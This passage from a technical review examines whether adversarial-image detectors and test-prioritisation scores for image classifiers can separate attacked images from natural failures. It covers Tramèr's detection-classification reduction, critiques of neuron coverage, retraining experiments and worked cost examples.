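The BIM-B images are deep inside the wrong class's region, so switching off neurons rarely changes the network's prediction. But they lie in sparser parts of the feature space than the noisy images do, which is why the combined detector detects them.

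Half of Ma and colleagues' negatives were noisy images, so by the formula for mixed negatives, an overall AUC of $A$ means an AUC of at least $2A - 1$ against the noisy images alone. This minimum is 0.979 for the Carlini-Wagner attack and 0.917 for JSMA. On this network, LID responded to something in these attacks that random noise of the same size doesn't produce.

The detector could still be responding to misclassification itself. Feinman and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network classified 79.2% of the noisy images correctly, but less than 1% of the JSMA and Carlini-Wagner images. If the network classified all the normal images in the negative class correctly and the noisy ones at this rate, a detector that responded only to misclassification would have an AUC of 0.948. The actual detector's AUC over all attacks was 0.855. A stricter control would keep only the noisy images that the network misclassifies.

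Before making the attacks, Ma and colleagues discarded every test image that the network misclassified. Their CIFAR-10 network was 84.56% accurate, so they removed about 1,540 natural errors, which were the negatives needed to test whether LID can tell adversarial images from natural errors.

### Natural failures respond to mutation like attacks

Wang and colleagues kept such images and reported their scores separately. They made 500 mutants of each network, for example by inverting the activations of a few neurons, and discarded any mutant with less than 90% of the original network's accuracy. An image's label change rate is the proportion of mutants that label it differently from the original network.

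The table gives the average rates and the reported AUCs for neuron-inverting mutants. The last column is an estimate calculated from Wang and colleagues' figures, because they didn't compare attacks with natural failures directly.

| Images | Label change rate | AUC against correct images | Estimated AUC against natural failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, correct | 3.9% | | |
| Digits, natural failures | 32.5% | 0.969 | |
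| Digits, Carlini-Wagner | 27.7% | 0.958 | 0.41 |
| Digits, JSMA | 59.1% | 0.997 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10, correct | 5.1% | | |
| CIFAR-10, natural failures | 32.2% | 0.919 | |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner | 34.0% | 0.926 | 0.53 |
| CIFAR-10, JSMA | 47.8% | 0.973 | 0.73 |

The estimate takes the spread $s$ of the rates in each group from the confidence interval around the group's average $m$, and treats the rates as normally distributed. The AUC is then about

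$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_{\text{attack}} - m_{\text{natural}}}{\sqrt{s_{\text{attack}}^2 + s_{\text{natural}}^2}}\right)$$

The same calculation comes within about 0.03 of the six AUCs that Wang and colleagues report against correct images.

By this estimate, the label change rate barely distinguishes Carlini-Wagner images from natural failures, though it easily separates both from correctly classified images. Wang and colleagues attribute this to both kinds lying near a decision boundary, which moves slightly in each mutant. JSMA images change class more often, so the rate can partly separate them from natural failures.

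### Ambiguous images need a different score

Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, studied ambiguous images, which a detector that flags low-confidence predictions could easily mistake for attacks. They ran each image through a network several times with dropout and compared two scores. Predictive entropy is the entropy of the average prediction. Mutual information is predictive entropy minus the average entropy of the individual runs.

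Suppose every run gives a digit probabilities of 0.5 for "one" and 0.5 for "seven". The average prediction and each run's prediction both have an entropy of 0.693, so the mutual information is zero. If half the runs instead give "one" a probability of 1 and the other half give "seven" a probability of 1, the average prediction is the same, but each run has zero entropy and the mutual information is 0.693. The first pattern fits an ambiguous digit, while the second fits an unfamiliar image, for which the training data don't determine the network's answer.

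To test this, Smith and Gal blended pairs of digits in two ways. Blending their pixels produced images unlike the training data, while blending their codes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, produced more plausible but ambiguous digits. Entropy was high for both kinds of blend, but mutual information peaked only for the pixel blends. A detector based on mutual information could therefore avoid the false alarms that one based on entropy would raise on ambiguous digits.

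Mutual information was less effective on photographs of cats and dogs. With ordinary and noisy test photographs as negatives, it had an AUC of 0.728 against the weaker of two BIM attacks and 0.557 against a fast gradient attack of the same strength. Entropy had an AUC of 0.071 against BIM because the attacked photographs nearly always had lower entropy than the negatives. Reversing the entropy score would give an AUC of 0.929, although Smith and Gal conclude that only mutual information gives a useful AUC.

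A tester would need to know the attack before reversing the score. For example, a reversed score could miss Carlini-Wagner images made with $\kappa = 0$, because their entropy is relatively high. Mutual information can't exceed the predictive entropy, so an attack that makes the average prediction nearly certain also makes the mutual information low. Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018) likewise found in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings* that confidence and uncertainty can both look normal when the output is wrong.

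A broader comparison came from Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*. They tested 16 supervisors, programs that watch a network and flag inputs it is likely to get wrong. They generated ambiguous images by combining features of two classes, and also used corrupted images, adversarial images from four attacks, and invalid ones such as clothing shown to a digit network. These are some of their AUCs against ordinary images, averaged over four network designs:

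| Score | Digits: ambiguous | Digits: adversarial | Digits: corrupted | Clothing: ambiguous | Clothing: adversarial | Clothing: corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGini | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| DSA | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.31 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| LSA | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Autoencoder | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

DeepGini did best on ambiguous images and DSA did much better on adversarial ones. A tester using both could guess that an image with low confidence and low surprise is ambiguous.

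DSA gives much less help in separating attacks from corruption. If its scores were normally distributed with the same spread in each group, its AUC for adversarial digits against corrupted ones would be

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(0.93) - \Phi^{-1}(0.87)\big) = 0.64$$

For clothing it would be 0.50, the same as guessing. Against ambiguous images, the same assumption gives 0.94 on both image sets.

The results for ambiguous images may not carry over to natural failures. Weiss and colleagues included generated ambiguous images in the training data, so similar test images were unlikely to count as surprising. They also looked through the 300 digits with the highest entropy in an ordinary test set of 10,000 and judged only 18 to be possibly ambiguous. The rest included invalid images and clear digits that the network classified with low confidence.

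### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

It is still unclear how well recent detectors tell adversarial images from natural errors. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.99 in a test with Gaussian noise and concludes that the detector doesn't mistake natural corruptions for attacks. A test with noise alone can't support such a broad conclusion, because the result may not hold for other corruptions. Ford and colleagues found, for example, that adversarial training greatly improved accuracy on speckle noise but reduced it in fog.

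JPEG compression can change a network's responses in much the same way as an attack. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) describes a test with 20 real images and several networks that recognise deepfakes. The test compared changes in the networks' responses with the typical pattern for adversarial images, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Compressed images scored above 0.92. The paper's text gives scores below 0.70 for noise and blur, but its table lists 0.890 for weak Gaussian noise and 0.765 for weak blur. The sample is small, but it is enough to show that a harmless change can trigger this kind of detector.

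Other work concentrates on clean and adversarial images. In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026), a detector trained on projected gradient descent remained effective on several other attacks, including Carlini-Wagner. This is good evidence that the detector transfers between attacks, but the AUCs were measured on a mix of clean and adversarial images, so they don't show how it treats natural failures. Even clean images can be hard to separate completely from adversarial ones. In *NCCR* (2025), adversarial images generally have higher detection scores, but some clean images score higher than some adversarial ones.

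*Towards Efficient and General-Purpose Few-Shot Misclassification Detection for Vision-Language Models* (2025) includes natural failures, but its detectors look for misclassification of any kind. All of them did much worse on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that Hendrycks and colleagues chose because networks fail on them, and on a companion collection. An attack detector that handles the natural failures in an ordinary test set would still need testing on photographs this hard.

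### Tramèr's reduction

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector able to cope with every small change to an image would imply a similarly robust classifier. In the proof, a detector is a classifier that may reject an image instead of naming a class. It is robust at distance $\epsilon$ for a clean image $x$ if it classifies $x$ correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every image within $\epsilon$ of $x$. From it, Tramèr builds a classifier that always names a class and is robust at $\epsilon/2$:

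1. Run the detector on the received image $\hat{x}$. If the detector names a class, output that class.
2. If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, search all images within $\epsilon/2$ of it for one that the detector accepts.
3. Output the class of the accepted image, or a random class if there is none.

Suppose an attacker has moved $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$ to make $\hat{x}$. If the detector names a class for $\hat{x}$, the class is right, because the image is within $\epsilon$ of $x$. If the detector rejects it, the search is certain to find an accepted image, since $x$ itself is within range. Any image $x'$ that it finds satisfies

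$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

The detector is robust over this whole distance, so the class it gives $x'$ must be right. By the same principle, an error-correcting code that can detect two errors can correct one.

Tramèr proved that a detector robust to perturbations of size up to $\epsilon$ can be turned into a classifier robust up to $\epsilon/2$. The classifier relies on a search that makes it impractically slow, but it needs no further training data. Tramèr argues that nobody knows how to make classifiers more robust through extra computation alone, so a claim of robust detection at $\epsilon$ should be as surprising as a claim of equally robust classification at $\epsilon/2$. He also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$ can be turned into an inefficient detector robust at $\epsilon$.

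Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier more robust than the best then available. Three examples, all with distances in $L_2$, show how much the gap varies:

| Detector | Distance $\epsilon$ | Robust accuracy implied by the detection results | Best classifier at $\epsilon/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, digits | 4.2 | At least 99% | 72% |
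| Miller and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 2.9 | At least 75% | 30% |
| Feinman and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 2.7 | At least 43% | 36% |

The implied figures assume that the attacks in each paper were close to the worst possible. Tramèr's main explanation for the gaps is that most of the papers tested only fixed attacks and then claimed robustness against all attacks. *GraphRectify* (2026) notes that attackers who take a detector into account can often evade it, even if it looked reliable in other tests.

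The theorem allows detection to improve as long as classification improves with it. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) reports that adding a detector to an adversarially trained classifier raised robust accuracy from 55.88% to 83.08% under an attack adapted to the detector. If that attack was close to the strongest possible, and false alarms on clean images counted as errors, the result would imply that a computationally inefficient classifier exists with 83.08% robust accuracy at half the perturbation distance.

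### What a tester with fixed attacks can still do

A tester who makes adversarial images with known attacks has an easier task than the one in Tramèr's theorem. The detector only has to recognise the images those attacks produce, and may fail on other images within the same distance. For example, it could flag 99% of JSMA images and still accept a slightly different image that is misclassified. The search in step 2 might find that image, and the slow classifier would then be wrong. High AUCs on fixed attacks therefore don't imply a robust classifier, and the theorem doesn't limit how high those AUCs can be.

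The theorem doesn't address whether a detector can tell attacks from natural failures either. Under its definitions, a natural failure is an error whether the detector rejects it or misclassifies it, and an attacked image is a success if the detector classifies it correctly. The theorem also measures every attack from a clean original, which an unmodified ImageNet-A photograph doesn't have.

An attack counts as known only if its strength and the network it was made against are also known. Ma and colleagues trained detectors on fast gradient attacks and tested them on BIM-B images from CIFAR-10. The LID detector had an AUC of 0.916, but one based on dropout uncertainty had only 0.027, so it ranked nearly all the attacked images below the negatives. In *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) found LID ineffective when the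 adversarial images came from an attack on a different network.

A tester can directly measure how well a detector separates adversarial images from natural failures by fixing the attack, its strength and the network, and using only natural failures as negatives. Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 collection has 951 natural failures and 1,000 images per attack. At that size, the AUC of a detector no better than guessing would have a margin of error of about 0.03, small enough to easily distinguish the estimated 0.53 for Carlini-Wagner images from the 0.73 for JSMA. Their 171 misclassified digits and 743 Carlini-Wagner digits would give a margin of about 0.05.

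## What a tester gains by sorting failures by kind

Telling adversarial images from natural failures takes extra work, and detectors often do it poorly. The work is worthwhile only if it changes what the tester does, such as which images they label, which numbers they report, which examples they use for retraining, or whether they call in a security team.

### Labels that come with the attack

Ranking reduces the number of images a tester has to label, but a tester who attacks a labelled image usually doesn't need a new label. A change too small for people to notice doesn't turn a seven into a nine, so the altered image keeps the original's label. The tester can find the failures by comparing the network's predictions with those labels.

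Feng and colleagues used four attacks to make 39,705 adversarial images for one digit-recognition network, about four for each of the 10,000 originals. A person who labels an original therefore also labels its adversarial copies. DeepGini's APFD was 0.984 on the originals and 0.991 on the combined set, but 80% of the combined set consisted of adversarial copies that needed no separate labelling.

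Inherited labels also make better rankings possible. Wang, Chen and colleagues, in *RobOT*, describe a system that generates altered images and retrains the network on them. One of its scores is the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. The usual loss is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class. These calculated examples, with two classes, show how it differs from DeepGini:

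| Probability of wrong class | Probability of correct class | DeepGini | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 4.61 |

Ranking images by loss puts confident errors first, while DeepGini puts them last. Computing the loss requires the correct label, so a tester can use it on adversarial images they made themselves but not on unlabelled images.

The argument from inherited labels applies only when the tester has the original image and its label. An attacker who uploads an altered photograph supplies neither, so a ranking that finds such images saves as much labelling as one that finds natural failures. Testers can still use attacks they generate themselves to check in advance whether a ranking would find such images. These test images don't need new labels, and testers can identify them from a record of how each was made, without a detector. The exception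 is an image altered so heavily that a person has to check whether its original label still applies.

### Adversarial images in the failure count

Adversarial images can make a testing method look better than it is, as research on neuron coverage shows. Neuron coverage is the proportion of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one image in the test set. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which four of six neurons exceed a threshold of 0 and one exceeds 0.75, so coverage is 67% at the first threshold and 17% at the second.

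Supporters of coverage measures expected test sets with higher coverage to reveal more mistakes. Some checked this by adding adversarial images to an ordinary test set and seeing whether coverage rose. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, point out that coverage may rise simply because the test set is larger. In their experiment, 5,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 images reached 58.53% coverage on the KMNC measure. Adding 5,000 Carlini-Wagner images raised coverage to 63.83%, but adding 5,000 more ordinary images raised it to 64.50%.

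They then compared test sets of equal size. Neuron-based coverage generally had at most a weak positive correlation with the share of failures. Likelihood-based surprise coverage had a moderate or stronger positive correlation in more than half of the nine combinations of network and data set.

Coverage measures divide a network's internal states into many small regions. According to Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, adversarial images occur throughout these regions, while the available natural images are very sparse. A search for adversarial images can therefore find failures almost anywhere, and researchers may mistakenly credit coverage for those failures. *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) summarises a related point, that the regions may be too coarse for adversarial images and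 too fine for natural failures.

Harel-Canada and colleagues' experiment fits this explanation. They modified two attacks, Carlini-Wagner and projected gradient descent, by adding a term that rewards more even activations and so raises coverage. They made 2,095 test sets, each from 100 images, for eight networks. Of 64 correlations between coverage and attack success, only two were strong and positive, and both came from Carlini-Wagner attacks on the same network. As they raised the term's weight from 0 to 100,000, average attack success fell from 65% to 35%.

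A second goal of any kind could make an attack less successful, so this fall in success doesn't prove that coverage itself does harm. But the attacks did best with no reward for coverage, so the failures came from the attack's search rather than from coverage. The experiment counts only successful attacks, so it doesn't show whether coverage helps find natural failures.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) report in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that, to their knowledge, work on coverage has concentrated on adversarial images and hardly evaluated other kinds of misclassified input.

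Counting natural and adversarial failures together can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a test set contains 200 natural failures and 1,800 adversarial ones, and a method finds 10% of the natural failures and 95% of the adversarial ones. The method finds 1,730 of the 2,000 failures, or 86.5%, which looks excellent even though it misses 180 natural failures. Experimenters can easily report the two rates separately, since they know which images they attacked.

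Li, Ma and colleagues reported no correlation between coverage and the number of misclassified natural inputs. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) claims that its results falsify this. But it measures which combinations of values occur in the data, not which neurons become active, so its results may support data coverage but can't support neuron coverage. It also compares natural inputs only with one another, so it already excludes adversarial images from the measurement.

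Attacked images can be useful tests even when they aren't failures. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues made 101 deliberately faulty versions of CIFAR-10 networks. The ordinary test images exposed 44 of them, and images that an attack had altered without changing the original prediction exposed 46. The difference is too small to show that the attacked images are better, but they are useful enough to keep in a test set and report separately.

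### Whether one repair serves both kinds

If retraining on adversarial images also fixed natural failures, a tester could retrain on the highest-ranked failures without sorting them by kind. The two best-known experiments on this question retrained only on altered images.

Feng and colleagues split their adversarial images in half. They ranked one half, added the top 1% to 10% to the training data, retrained the network and measured its accuracy on the other half. When they added the top 10%, the average accuracy over eight networks was 0.96 with DeepGini's ranking, compared with 0.83 to 0.85 with rankings based on coverage.

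The experiment used adversarial images because the networks already classified more than 90% of the original images correctly, which left little room to show an improvement. It therefore didn't test whether retraining repairs natural failures. It also evaluated the retrained networks on attacks made against the old ones, while a real attacker could search for new attacks on the retrained networks.

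Wang, Chen and colleagues measured accuracy on unmodified images. They attacked images with the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent, then retrained each network with 10% of the attacked images. The table converts their accuracies into numbers of natural failures.

| Test set | Images | Natural failures before | Natural failures after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10,000 | 98 | 105 |
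| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 10,000 | 930 | 937 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 26,032 | 2,905 | 3,350 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 961 | 987 |

The number of natural failures rose on all four sets. Three of the increases are small enough to be chance, but the increase of 445 on house numbers is less likely to be. Retraining may also have fixed some natural failures and created others, which the totals would not show.

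The repair didn't even carry over well to other altered images. Wang, Chen and colleagues took the networks retrained on adversarial images and tested them on images from three tools that alter pictures to raise neuron coverage. Average accuracy was 72% to 80% on digits, but only 14% to 19% on CIFAR-10.

Their comparison with DeepGini shows that finding failures and choosing training images are different tasks. Their preferred score measures how steeply the loss still changes around an altered image. A low score suggests that the attack has almost reached the highest loss nearby. One of their methods ranks images by this score and takes half of the training images from each end, to include both strong and weak attacks. In almost every comparison, training on the images their methods chose made the network more robust than training on DeepGini's choices. They attribute this to DeepGini's tendency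 to select images with lower loss, which fits the two-class example above.

Neither experiment included the reverse case, retraining on natural failures and testing on attacks. Ford and colleagues' mixed results with noise and fog suggest that whether retraining on one kind of failure helps with another depends on the kinds involved. When Zhang and colleagues retrained on images from one fault cluster, it helped with the rest of that cluster much more than with other clusters. A tester who wants to repair both natural and adversarial failures therefore needs separate held-out images of each, because an improvement on one doesn't guarantee an improvement on the other.

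### Calling a security team or cleaning the lens

The cause of a failure can also determine who should deal with it. If a camera produces blurred pictures, engineers can clean the lens, replace the hardware or collect blurred training images. If someone is sending adversarial images, a security team would want to know where the images came from, what else the sender has submitted and how much access they have to the network. Retraining on those images might stop those attacks, but the sender could search for new ones.

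Kim, Humbatova and colleagues similarly distinguish functional testing from security testing. They argue that in functional testing, handling ordinary and borderline inputs correctly is at least as important as withstanding attacks. They recommend that test sets include ordinary, borderline and adversarial inputs.

This argument is weaker in practice because nobody records where a deployed system's images come from, and detectors help less than their scores suggest when attacks are rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 failures are attacks, and a detector flags 90% of the attacks and 10% of the natural failures. It flags 9 attacks and 99 natural failures, so only one in twelve flagged failures is an attack. Some real detectors would do worse.

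A detector's flag alone is a weak reason to start a full investigation, but it can still be a reason to check other evidence. For example, 20 flagged images from one account are more suspicious than 20 from 20 different accounts. Narrowing 1,000 failures down to 108 also makes such checks quicker.

### The case for ignoring the kind

A tester may reasonably want to find failures without sorting them by kind. A misread stop sign is dangerous whether an attacker or the weather caused the mistake. If the tester only has to decide whether the network is good enough to release, the number of failures may be all that matters. Some rotated photographs also cannot be sorted, because either an adversarial search or a crooked camera could have set the angle. The same training examples would help in both cases.

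Sorting by cause may be more useful than sorting by origin. Like Zhang and colleagues' study, *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) groups similar failures to approximate their shared causes. A tester who sees a group of misread sevens with short bars can guess what training data to add without knowing where each image came from. This is a strong argument against sorting natural, rotated and corrupted images by origin. The argument is weaker for attacks, because an attacker can respond to the repair.

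The kind of failure matters in this invented example. A tester can label only 100 images and has two rankings to choose between, each of which puts 60 failures in its first 100 places. In both rankings, the other 40 images are unmodified and correctly classified.

| First 100 images | Ranking A | Ranking B |
|---|---|---|
| Natural failures | 50 | 10 |
| Adversarial failures | 10 | 50 |
| Correctly classified | 40 | 40 |

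If a label costs $1 and every failure is worth $20, both rankings have a net value of $1,100. If the 60 failures also appear at the same ranks in both, the rankings have the same RAUC-100. A tester who cares only about the number of failures can choose either.

If each natural failure is worth $v_n$ and each adversarial one $v_a$, ranking A is worth $40(v_n - v_a)$ more than ranking B. With $v_n = 20$ and $v_a = 40$, B is worth $800 more than A. Adversarial failures could be worth more than natural ones if the tester needs many attacked images for retraining.

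But A can be the better choice even when attacks are very important. Suppose that the first attack the tester recognises is worth $1,000 because it starts an investigation, and that further attacks add nothing. Ranking A is then worth $1,900 and B $1,100, because A's ten attacks are enough to start the investigation and A also finds 40 more natural failures than B. A third ranking with 60 natural failures and no attacks would be worth only $1,100.

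A tester who made the attacks from labelled images already knows the attacks' labels. With ranking A, the tester then has to label 90 images and finds 50 natural failures, while with B the tester has to label 50 and finds 10. The tester could spend B's 50 spare labels on the next images in its list, but 40 of those images would have to be natural failures for B to match A.

The tester has to choose a ranking before seeing any of these results. Experiments that report each kind of failure separately would help with that choice, even if nobody can reliably sort later images by kind.
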